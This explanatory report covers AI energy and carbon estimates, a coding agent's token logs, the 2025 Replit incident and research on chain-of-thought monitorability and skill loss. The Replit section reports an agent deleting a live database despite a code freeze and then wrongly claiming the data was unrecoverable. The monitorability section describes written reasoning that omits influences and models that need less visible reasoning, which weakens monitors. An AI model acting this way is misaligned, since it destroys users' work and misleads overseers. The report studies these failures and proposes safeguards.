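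Hardware also looks more important in these totals than in the figure for one prompt. Alphabet attributes 9.0 million tonnes mainly to equipment and construction, over three times its market-based emissions from energy. Hardware accounts for less than a third of the carbon in Google's figure for one prompt. Elsworth and colleagues spread the emissions from making each machine over its working life and left out the buildings. Alphabet's total counts new equipment in the year the company buys it, and the company is buying a great deal.

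Google's total electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, the largest increase in its history, and its emissions rose by 18%, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*. A median prompt used much less energy by then, but the energy used by new machines outweighed the savings on each task.

### Data centres worldwide and in one place

A billion Gemini prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use about 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.2% of Alphabet's energy. The rest goes to Google's other services, its cloud customers, training and AI tasks heavier than short chats, but Alphabet doesn't publish a breakdown.

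The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. The 2025 figure was about 1.7% of world consumption, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The share should reach around 3% by 2030. The data-centre totals include sites not used for AI. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres.

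Data centres can place a heavy load on local grids even if they use a small share of the world's electricity. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW of power, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will probably never build many of them, but the grid operator has to plan for the requests.

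Residents of Horndal, a small town in Sweden, worried that a Google data centre would draw water from a nearby lake. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* reports that when Google began construction in June 2026, it had chosen a design that cools the machines with air. This protects the lake, but cooling without water generally takes more electricity. A person who sends a prompt from another country cannot know whether it adds to water or electricity use.

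### Whether one person's use matters

The blogger Andy Masley argues that chatbots hardly raise anyone's carbon footprint, and that worrying about them draws attention away from driving, meat and fossil-fuel power stations. He accepts in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* that AI in general harms some local environments and that future AI will be a problem.

By Google's and Mistral's figures, chatting with a language model adds little to a person's carbon footprint. Someone who sends 50 prompts a day for a year causes about 1.7 kg of CO₂ equivalent by Google's figures, which use location-based accounting, or 21 kg by Mistral's. Hausfather puts the average American's footprint at about 18 tonnes a year, so even the higher figure is around 0.1% of it. The IEA calculates that if simple AI queries replaced every conventional web search, they would use less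 than 4 TWh of electricity a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

The usual reply is that total energy use is still large, even though each request uses little. Hausfather notes that AI chips have become about 150 times as energy-efficient since 2016, while the energy used for AI has kept growing. When computing gets cheaper, people use more of it, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Work is also moving from short chats to agents and video, which the IEA says can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query.

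One person's chats are still insignificant under the growth argument, and Hausfather doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks heavy users would achieve little by cutting back, and that the source of the electricity matters most. He estimates that running his own agents on largely clean power would cut their emissions by about 90%. The growth argument is therefore mainly a reason for AI companies to change what they build and buy.

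Developers choosing a model for a product can affect more emissions than individual users can. A feature that requests a million 400-token replies a day would cause about 416 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent a year at Mistral's rate. Mistral found that impacts rise roughly in proportion to a model's size, so a model a tenth as large might save more than 370 tonnes of that. Size is only a rough guide, though. In tests for Arcep's report, some models of very different sizes used the same amount of energy, and some of the more efficient ones gave answers as relevant as those of large models. Developers can test a few models on the actual task and use the most energy-efficient one that does it well.

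Yan and colleagues estimated that agent tasks with a 24-hour deadline would emit up to 57.9% less carbon than the average for four grids if software moved them to cleaner hours and cleaner grids. A company that controls where its models run can do this, but most customers of a hosted model can't choose the data centre.

### What providers have to disclose

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document how much energy the models consume, as The Decoder noted when Mistral published its assessment. Annex XI of the Act specifies the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If a provider doesn't know the figure, it may estimate it from the computing resources used. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but the provider doesn't have to publish it, and the annex doesn't cover water or carbon. Most free, open-source models are exempt. The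 Act therefore gives little direct help to a developer who wants to compare two models.

Arcep recommends that the EU require more environmental transparency from chip suppliers and the main AI providers. In the United States, Senator Markey and Representative Beyer introduced a bill in March 2026 that would make data centres report their environmental and energy impacts, according to *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026).

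California already requires large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, including those from outside the state. Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with the carbon accounting company Watershed to comply, and that OpenAI is coordinating with its data centre partners. Their disclosures should give the first company-wide emissions totals for two of the largest model providers, but they won't show the emissions from a single request.

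Boris Gamazaychikov, who co-founded Sustainable AI Group, told Axios that he expects no new regulation soon and thinks pressure from business customers is more likely to produce better figures. His firm advises such customers, so he has an interest in that prediction. Still, a company that buys model access for hundreds of developers can ask the provider for energy use per token, and the accounting method behind the figure, before it signs a contract.

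## The energy used by one engineer's coding agent over ten weeks

Between 9 June and 18 August 2026, an engineer in an industrial research group used Anthropic's Claude Code for everyday work on six projects. The logs record 0.99 billion tokens, 94.8% of which were stored context that the model read again. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) estimate the electricity used for this work at about 250 kWh by one method and about 10 kWh by another. Published figures for chat prompts can't be used to determine which estimate is more accurate, because they cover a single question and answer.

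### What the logs contain

The engineer held 42 sessions, or separate conversations with the agent. Vartziotis and colleagues divided them into 752 episodes, each running from one request by the engineer to the next. An average episode used about five calls to the model and 1.3 million tokens.

| Type of token | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stored context, read again | 940 million | 94.75% |
| New input, processed and then stored | 48 million | 4.87% |
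| Output | 3.6 million | 0.36% |
| Other new input | 0.17 million | 0.02% |

For each token the model wrote, it read about 260 stored ones. In the longer sessions, the stored context per call grew from an average of 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of the session to 372,000 in the last. Within a single episode it grew only 1.4-fold, so most of the context came from earlier requests. The model had to read all the stored context again even to answer a simple question late in a session. When the engineer only wanted something explained, the median episode took 182,000 tokens, although most of these episodes involved no tools.

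Developers checking their own logs can easily miscount tokens. Claude Code repeats the token count for each part of a reply, so adding up the entries would have given 2.1 billion tokens. The main log also includes only the last call of each subagent. This undercounts the tokens in delegated work tenfold, though correcting it raises the energy estimate by only about 5%.

One engineer's habits don't represent everyone's, and Vartziotis and colleagues included only project folders with more than about a million tokens. But the mix of tokens is probably typical of Claude Code. In the article that Skeptical Science republished, Zeke Hausfather reports that he used 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks, of which 96% were stored context and 0.4% were output.

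### Why stored text still costs energy

An agent rereads its context because the control program sends all of it to the model again at every step. With prompt caching, the provider stores the model's intermediate results for text that hasn't changed.

The stored results consist of keys and values, which are numbers that the model uses to look back at earlier tokens. Caching avoids computing them again, but the chip must still fetch them from memory for every new token it writes. For a context of C tokens and a reply of T tokens, the number of fetches is:

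C × T + T × (T − 1) / 2

The second term covers the reply's own earlier tokens. Vartziotis and colleagues picked a typical request from the logs, with 804 new tokens, 153,355 stored tokens and 389 output tokens. The new and stored tokens add up to a context of 154,159 tokens, so the formula gives about 60 million fetches.

In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, the keys and values for one token take up 2 × 80 layers × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. Those for the whole context take up about 50 GB, and the chip reads all of them for each of the 389 output tokens.

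The energy estimate for this one request depends almost entirely on how the method charges for the stored tokens:

| Treatment of stored tokens | Energy for the request |
|---|---|
| Free | 0.66 Wh |
| Fetched from memory for each output token | 11.5 Wh |
| Processed again as new input | 30.1 Wh |

The lowest estimate leaves out the 60 million fetches, and the highest includes computation that caching avoids. The middle estimate is closest to how the system works, but its accuracy depends on the assumed energy per fetch.

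### Two totals for the same work

The 10 kWh total comes from EcoLogits, an open-source tool that calculates the chips' energy from output tokens alone. The 250 kWh total comes from Vartziotis and colleagues' own method, which also counts the energy used to process new input and fetch stored context. Dividing each total by the 752 episodes gives the energy and carbon per episode.

| | EcoLogits | Method that counts context |
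|---|---|---|
| Electricity over ten weeks | 9.9 kWh | 248 kWh |
| Electricity per episode | 13 Wh | 330 Wh |
| Carbon over ten weeks | 4.0 kg | 96 kg |
| Carbon per episode | 5.3 g | 128 g |

The carbon figures assume the average US grid, which emits 384 g of CO₂ equivalent per kWh. By the higher estimate, an episode uses 0.330 kWh of electricity, which emits 0.330 × 384 ≈ 127 g, and making the hardware adds about 1 g. The ten-week total of 96 kg would be 9.7 kg on Sweden's grid and 147 kg on Poland's. Nobody outside Anthropic knows which grid supplied the power.

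Nobody metered Anthropic's hardware, and nobody has validated either method on contexts this long. An earlier version of the method that gives the higher total matched measurements to within 5% to 27%, but only for requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens. The median context in these logs was about 300 times as long. Anthropic also doesn't publish the size of its models, and varying the size alone within a plausible range changes the higher total from 105 to 585 kWh.

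The figure of 248 kWh is probably too high. An Nvidia H100 chip running at full power uses about 26 trillionths of a joule to read one bit from memory. At that rate, the fetches in the Llama-sized example would use about 1.1 Wh. By Vartziotis and colleagues' method, the fetches in the typical request use 3.7 Wh, even with their lowest guess at the model's size. Using the H100 rate instead would cut their low estimate for the ten weeks from 105 to 33 kWh, or only to 98 kWh if one correction factor is read differently. Vartziotis and colleagues accept that their figures are probably at or near the high end of the plausible range.

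Hausfather's estimate falls between the two. He assumed that a stored token takes 10% as much energy as a new one, in line with Anthropic's prices, and arrived at about 170 kWh for his 3.2 billion tokens. At the same rate, the engineer's work would have used about 53 kWh. Couch (2026) also applied per-token estimates to logs in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. Hausfather reports the result as 41 Wh for a median session of 592,000 tokens, or about 69 Wh per million tokens, compared with his own 53. The agreement is weak evidence for either estimate because both used the 10% ratio and Hausfather based part of his range on Couch's figures.

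### Measurements on open models

Researchers can measure energy directly when they run an open model on their own chips. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long Live the Librarian!* for agents that fixed real bugs with Qwen models. For a 27-billion-parameter model, they estimated 3.5 joules per output token, 0.034 joules per new input token and 0.002 joules per stored token. At these rates, the engineer's typical request would use about 0.47 Wh, and the stored tokens would account for only 18% of that.

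This result is much closer to the EcoLogits estimate, but it probably understates the energy Claude needs. Cho and colleagues measured only the chip's energy above its idle level, on a model that is probably smaller than the ones the engineer used. Their contexts were also shorter than the engineer's, and few of their tasks exceeded 96,000 tokens.

Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, tested contexts of up to 112,000 tokens on small models. At that length, an output token took about 750 times as much energy as a new input token in an efficient setup. But the energy for an output token includes fetching the context while the model writes that token, so the ratio doesn't show that long contexts use little energy.

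The tests also ran one request at a time. A chip then has to load the model's weights to produce each token for one user, which takes a lot of energy. A commercial provider processes many requests together, so each load of the weights serves all of them, but the provider has to read each user's context separately. Context therefore probably accounts for a larger share of the energy at Anthropic than in these tests.

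Vartziotis and colleagues timed three open models to check that long contexts slow down text generation. With about 93,000 tokens of context, reading the context accounted for 68% of the time per output token for Llama 3.3 70B and 45% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. With about 1,000 tokens, it accounted for 1% to 3%. Although the test measured time rather than energy, it is strong evidence that EcoLogits leaves out energy used to read the context during generation. The ten-week total seems more likely to be some tens of kWh than either 10 or 250, though only Anthropic could confirm it.

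### Energy and carbon per task in other studies

*Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki, 2026) estimates the carbon emitted for each task an agent solved. It tested three models on the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a test built from real bug reports in Python projects, and excluded a few tasks that failed to finish. The last column of the table converts the results from Sweden's grid to the US average used above.

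| Model | Tasks solved | Energy per attempted task | Carbon per solved task, Sweden | Carbon per solved task, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.0% | 2.3 Wh | 0.5 g | 3.8 g |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 81.2% | 29.2 Wh | 1.7 g | 15 g |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 41.7 Wh | 2.8 g | 25 g |

These figures are much lower than 128 g per episode, largely because of the grid and the counting method. Sweden's electricity produces about a fifteenth as much carbon per kWh as the US average. Ruf and colleagues also used EcoLogits' approach and counted energy only for output tokens, although input made up more than 99% of the tokens. On the US grid, their results would be similar to or somewhat above the 5.3 g that EcoLogits gives for the engineer's average episode. The units also differ, because an episode can be a quick question and doesn't have to succeed.

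In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) measured energy use on three of their own machines, mostly with models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. They report kWh per run over a whole dataset, which for code generation is 164 short Python problems. On their largest server, the model that used the least energy took 0.045 kWh per run, or 0.27 Wh per problem. The model that used the most, which has 20 billion parameters, took 2.7 Wh per problem.

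Each problem in this test is a single function with a description, and the context could hold at most 4,096 tokens. The engineer's agent used a much larger model and about 38 times as much context in a typical request. The measurement covers only the energy attributed to the running program and excludes cooling and idle machines. Its figures are the most reliable of the three sets for the work they cover, but that work has little in common with a long agent session.

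### Fresh sessions and shorter replies

Starting a new session for each unrelated task is probably the easiest way to save energy. Vartziotis and colleagues recalculated the energy used over the ten weeks as if every episode had started without the earlier conversation, and their estimate fell from 248 to 97 kWh. This is an upper limit on the saving, because they kept all the requests the same, whereas in practice the agent would sometimes have to find lost information again.

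Cutting context in the middle of a task can increase energy use. Cho and colleagues tested a setting that kept only the last five tool results in the context. Energy use rose by 11% to 54% in all four of their comparisons, and the agents solved fewer tasks. In most cases, the agents wrote more because they had to search the code again. Editing the earlier context may also have made some of the stored results unusable. Developers should therefore clear the context between tasks, not during them.

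Shorter replies save energy under every method. When Cho and colleagues told teams of agents to write very tersely, energy use fell by 15% to 35%. The share of tasks solved fell by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points in three of the four comparisons and rose slightly in the other. Cho and colleagues also built a search assistant that stores what it has already looked up, which cut energy use by 11% to 30% with little change in success. A developer can add an instruction to be terse to a prompt in seconds, whereas using the search assistant requires changes to the agent's software.

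### Smaller models and fewer retries

Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's large Opus model would use about ten times as much energy as its small Haiku model for the same number of tokens. Hausfather suggests a factor of 5 to 7. Neither estimate accounts for the possibility that the small model needs more steps or fails more often. In the tests reported in *SWEnergy* (2025), small models often used energy without solving anything. One agent system running Google's Gemma model used an average of about 60 Wh in runs that solved no tasks.

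A developer can try a small model first and switch to a large one if it fails. In Ruf and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-mini used 2.3 Wh per task and failed on 75% of them. If GPT-5.3-codex then took over the failures at its average cost, the energy per task would be:

2.3 + 0.75 × 29.2 = 24.2 Wh

Using GPT-5.3-codex from the start takes 29.2 Wh, so this plan would save about 17% of the energy. It would save almost no money, because both approaches cost about 49 cents per task at the study's prices. The energy saving is uncertain, since GPT-4.1-mini needed more steps and the estimate leaves out its context. The plan works better with a newer small model that succeeds more often, but it works only if tests can show when that model has failed.

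More attempts bring diminishing returns. On a set of maths problems, GPT-4.1-mini got 44% right in one call and 59% after two rounds of checking its own work, while the estimated carbon nearly tripled. Further rounds brought no significant gain. After five calls, its carbon exceeded that of the larger GPT-4.1, which got 60% right in one call. Tests give coding agents more useful feedback, so the best number of attempts may differ for them. Still, a developer whose agent has failed two or three times should probably give it better information or a stronger model before trying again.

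Astekin and colleagues found that teams of four agents used 6.36 times as much energy as a direct question to the model, averaged over five kinds of task. The direct question had the best average score in four of the five. The teams scored higher than the direct question at finding vulnerabilities, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Timing and the efficiency of the software

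Running an agent when the grid is cleaner helps only if the developer knows where the model runs. A developer with a local model can delay a long job until a windy night or a sunny afternoon, but with a hosted model the provider mostly makes that choice.

The program that the agent writes may use much more energy than the agent did. If the agent uses 330 Wh to produce an optimisation that saves 1 Wh a day on each of 1,000 servers, the savings match the agent's use in about eight hours. A feature that wasted 1 Wh a day on each server would add to the footprint just as quickly, so developers have good reason to measure a program's speed and energy use before release.

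In *How Do Agentic AI Systems Deal With Software Energy Concerns?*, Mitul, Opu and colleagues (2025) found 216 pull requests by agents that explicitly dealt with energy, 79 of which aimed to reduce its use. The most common method was to avoid unnecessary work, such as repeated calculations. Earlier research supported nearly all the methods, but Mitul and colleagues did not measure whether these changes saved energy.

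Maintainers accepted about 87% of the energy-related pull requests, compared with 92% of others, and optimisations were among the most often rejected. The optimisations tended to be larger changes. Mitul and colleagues attribute the rejections to reduced maintainability, which is plausible, but the size of a change is only indirect evidence of that. A developer could ask the agent to make a small change to the slowest part of the program and take measurements before and after.

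### Whether faster work saves energy

An agent could in principle save electricity by finishing a job sooner. Hausfather puts his laptop's power at about 50 watts. An average episode would therefore have to save about 16 minutes of laptop use to break even under the EcoLogits estimate of 13 Wh, or 6.6 hours under the higher estimate of 330 Wh. If the ten-week total were 50 kWh, the break-even point would be about 80 minutes per episode.

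Even then, the agent saves energy only if the developer switches the laptop off. Most people will use the saved time for more work, some of which would never have happened without the agent. Hausfather, for example, made axolotl-themed games with his daughter. Such uses add to total electricity use, though they may well be worth it.

None of these researchers compared a developer's total energy use with and without an agent, so there is no good evidence yet that faster work lowers it. Hausfather's experience suggests that total use increases. With 2020-era hardware, his eight weeks of agent use would have taken about 950 kWh instead of 170, but he would hardly have used an agent so much if it had needed that much energy. At his actual rate, he would use about 1.1 MWh a year, a tenth of what an average American household consumes.

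### Who can afford the computing

The price of a task varies between models even more than its estimated energy use. In Ruf and colleagues' tests, an attempt cost $0.12 with GPT-4.1-mini, $0.50 with GPT-5.3-codex and $2.91 with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus cost almost six times as much as GPT-5.3-codex, but its estimated energy use was only about 1.4 times as high, so price is a poor guide to how much energy a model uses.

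Ten such tasks a day for 220 working days would cost about $6,400 a year with Opus, $1,090 with GPT-5.3-codex and $270 with GPT-4.1-mini. A company that employs well-paid engineers can easily justify $6,400, but even $1,090 may be too much for a student, an unpaid maintainer or a developer in a low-wage country. Subscriptions can be much cheaper, as Discourse found with its security scans, but a provider that subsidises them can raise the price or tighten the limits.

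Running a small model locally avoids these fees, but the developer needs suitable hardware and has to wait longer for answers. Astekin and colleagues' workstation, with a 12 GB graphics card, took about 45 minutes to answer the 164 Python problems directly, while their largest server took 12 minutes. The workstation could not run the 20-billion-parameter model. Small models did well on these short problems, but that is little help to a developer who needs an agent for a large project.

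People who can't afford strong models may fall behind in security as well as speed. A volunteer may be unable to pay for the security scans that a company runs routinely, even though attackers can scan the same public code. Providers could reduce this gap by giving maintainers and students free access. Users can also lower their costs by clearing the context between tasks, because Anthropic still charges about a tenth of the normal input price for stored tokens. At that rate, the engineer's 940 million stored tokens would cost as much as 94 million new ones, nearly twice the number of new input tokens in the logs.

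## The Replit database deletion: what an agent can explain about its actions

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building on Replit, a website where people create and run software by describing what they want. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, had told the agent not to change anything. When he asked about the deletion, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and that the data could not be recovered. The data was recoverable, and there is no good evidence that the agent panicked.

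### What happened

Lemkin first blogged about the project on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces his post of 18 July, in which he wrote that the agent had deleted the production database the day before, despite a code freeze. A production database holds a live application's data, and a code freeze is a period when nobody may change the program. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page dates the incident to 18 July, probably because Lemkin's posts appeared that day.

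The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the data was real but the application was a demo, and that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The engineer Jack Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. Fortune also reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the data was restored from a backup. Both accounts may be true, since Lemkin could have used Replit's backup.

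Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Much of the rest depends on Lemkin's word:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted production data | Lemkin and Masad |
| A backup could restore the project | Masad and Replit's documentation |
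| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Lemkin; Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes in general |
| The agent said the data was unrecoverable | Lemkin |
| The agent made up test results and user data | Lemkin |

Lemkin shared screenshots of some of the agent's replies, but The Stack points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Outsiders therefore can't tell how he worded the freeze, or whether a later request seemed to lift it. The deletion itself is well established, because Masad confirmed it and had no reason to do so unless it had happened. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

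### What Replit changed

At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online. An agent trying out a change could therefore damage live data. Masad said his team had started work over the weekend on automatically separating the testing and production databases.

Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes how Replit separates the development and production databases in new applications. Production starts with an empty database, and changes made during development go into a separate one. A developer has to move those changes into production manually.

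Masad also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent but it cannot change their code. Until then, according to Lemkin's company, SaaStr, users could not discuss a plan without putting their code at risk. SaaStr also writes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain its wrong answer about the rollback.

Lemkin himself could have read that documentation. The Stack quotes its statement that a rollback also reverses database changes, and suggests he was at fault for not checking. This criticism is partly fair, but people who build software by chatting with an agent will naturally ask it for help when something breaks.

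Replit's *Data recovery* page says that users on every plan can now restore the development database to a checkpoint, while the production database can be restored to a chosen point in time. The Core plan keeps seven days of production history.

### What the logs can show and what they can't

Someone who asks why the agent deleted the database may want to know what the agent did, what inside the model produced the command, or whether the model's own explanation is true, and each question needs different evidence.

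Logs can show what the agent did. The control program carries out every command the model requests, so it can record each command, its time and its result without relying on the model. The database can keep its own record. These logs could show whether the agent ran one destructive command or several, and what it had read just before. A summary that the model writes afterwards is much weaker evidence, even if the developer saves it in a log file.

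Finding out what inside the model produced the command is much harder. The Stack reports that Lemkin's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin had the screenshots and Replit had the logs, but only Anthropic could therefore examine the models' internal calculations.

Replit could still run an experiment without access to the model's internal calculations. It could give the model the same context 100 times in a copy of the project, then repeat the test with one thing changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model deleted the database in 8 runs when the freeze instruction was far back in the context, and in none when the instruction came immediately before the task. That result would suggest that the instruction's position mattered, but it would not show which calculations were responsible.

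Developers can use the logs to confirm the model's statement "I ran a command without permission", because logs record events. But "I panicked" is a claim about why the model ran the command, and the logs contain nothing to check it against.

### Why "I panicked" is new text

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the model generated a reply from the conversation so far, as it would for any other question. The software doesn't store a reason for the deletion that the model could have looked up.

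The keys and values that the model uses to access earlier tokens retain some traces of the earlier calculation, which may include information about why it produced the command. But nothing in the process makes the model base its explanation on that information, and training mostly rewards text that fits the conversation.

People who have made a serious mistake at work often write that they panicked, so "panicked" is a likely continuation after an angry question about a deleted database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent calling the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment", which also sounds like an employee's apology. The model could produce both phrases from the visible conversation alone, so they don't show that anything like panic came before the command.

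Journalists also wrote that the agent lied and tried to cover up the deletion. The agent's wrong statement that a rollback was impossible doesn't establish that. A deleted database can't be recovered without a backup, so a model with no information about Replit's backups could easily generate that statement.

An explanation can still be right, as the agents' accounts of copying insecure code often were in the ETH Zurich study. But Lemkin had no such experiment to check the agent's answer against.

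### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text could be better evidence than a later apology, because it comes before the action and can influence it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls such reasoning faithful to the extent that the written steps match those the model actually used.

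Researchers usually can't observe those steps directly, so they look for inconsistencies. They might ask a model whether one river is longer than another, then reverse the question. If the model answers yes both times, with a different argument each time, at least one argument probably didn't determine its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another kind of test, in which researchers cut the model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

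In the 2025 Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In most cases, the reasoning left out something that had affected the answer. The rest of the reasoning may still have been accurate, and a remark about a professor is an artificial kind of influence. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

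*Lie to Me* cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than older models without reasoning training, though the study tested only hints that appealed to someone's opinion. Even incomplete reasoning can be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at its actions and outputs.

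### Newer models need less written reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes a model as monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which reports what makes a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control the content of their reasoning when asked.

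The ability to manage without written reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell. A base model is one that has learned to predict text but has not yet had the later training. Perplexity comes from the average of −log p that training lowers:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probability is 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. Lower perplexity means better prediction, which is the basic aim of training. Wang and colleagues found that better prediction also helps a model do more without writing out its reasoning. Some changes to the model's architecture had the same effect.

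Models could gain more control over their written reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a company rewards a model for successful answers, and through training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. They nevertheless expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

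Other recent work supports this. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models released since 2019 on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The question length at which models reach that success rate has doubled about every year, and another two years at that rate would bring it to 12 minutes. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties UK AISI relies on to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

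According to Ana Maria Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers noticed that OpenAI's newest model at the time seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the forum writer draganover asks every leading company to publish how much its models can do without written reasoning as their perplexity falls.

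A person would probably need much less than three minutes of thought to choose to run a database command. A developer may therefore see no warning in the agent's reasoning before a harmful command, even if the agent writes long explanations for harder tasks. A warning is still worth acting on, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the next command is safe.

### What developers learn when AI helps them

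If the model's account is unreliable, someone else has to understand the program well enough to notice when the account is wrong. Developers in DORA's interviews worried about losing their skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested a related concern, that programmers learn a new skill less well when AI helps them.

The researchers recruited 52 software engineers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Half of them could use a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, printing a message every second while other functions ran and retrieving records while dealing with missing ones. The engineers then took a 14-question quiz without AI. They knew the quiz was coming but were told to finish the tasks as fast as possible.

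According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), at about three quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill a person needs most when an agent makes a mistake. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

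Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
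| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those who worked without AI, while the other twelve averaged 33%. This suggests that asking for explanations preserves learning, but the participants chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The 86% comes from only two people.

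Participants without AI also ran into more errors. Shen and Tamkin suspect fixing these errors taught them debugging, which is plausible but untested. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, though 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, so experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. The quiz came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what participants remembered a month later. An agent that writes whole features could leave a developer with even less practice than a chat assistant does, but Shen and Tamkin didn't test one.

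Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which some of the 211 participants were given an AI assistant. Access to it raised their later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. Participants who used it to explain concepts gained the most, while those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate results but lowered later ones, especially for people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

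Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite competitions. This is only a correlation, though it fits the idea that the effect of AI help depends on how people use it.

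Good results with AI can also hide the problem. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, and some asked AI for help. When the help was no longer available, those who had asked for it solved 3.42 items a minute, while the others solved 3.86. The first group's earlier results had made them look better than they were on their own. A manager who judges developers by the features they deliver with an agent could overestimate their skill in the same way.

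### What can replace an explanation

A developer can block a delete command without knowing why the model produced it. If the agent's database account has read-only permission, the database will reject any delete command the agent sends. A freeze written into the prompt doesn't guarantee this, because the model can still generate a command that violates it. When an agent needs to change data, it can work on a copy until a person approves moving the changes to production.

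Backups make many mistakes reversible, but not all. With one backup a day, a failure at a random time destroys an average of 12 hours of new data. Restoring to a chosen moment loses much less, but on Replit's Core plan it can't repair damage noticed eight days later, such as wrong prices an agent wrote into a few records, and no backup can undo a sent email or a payment. Developers should also practise a restore before an emergency and keep backups where the agent can't reach them.

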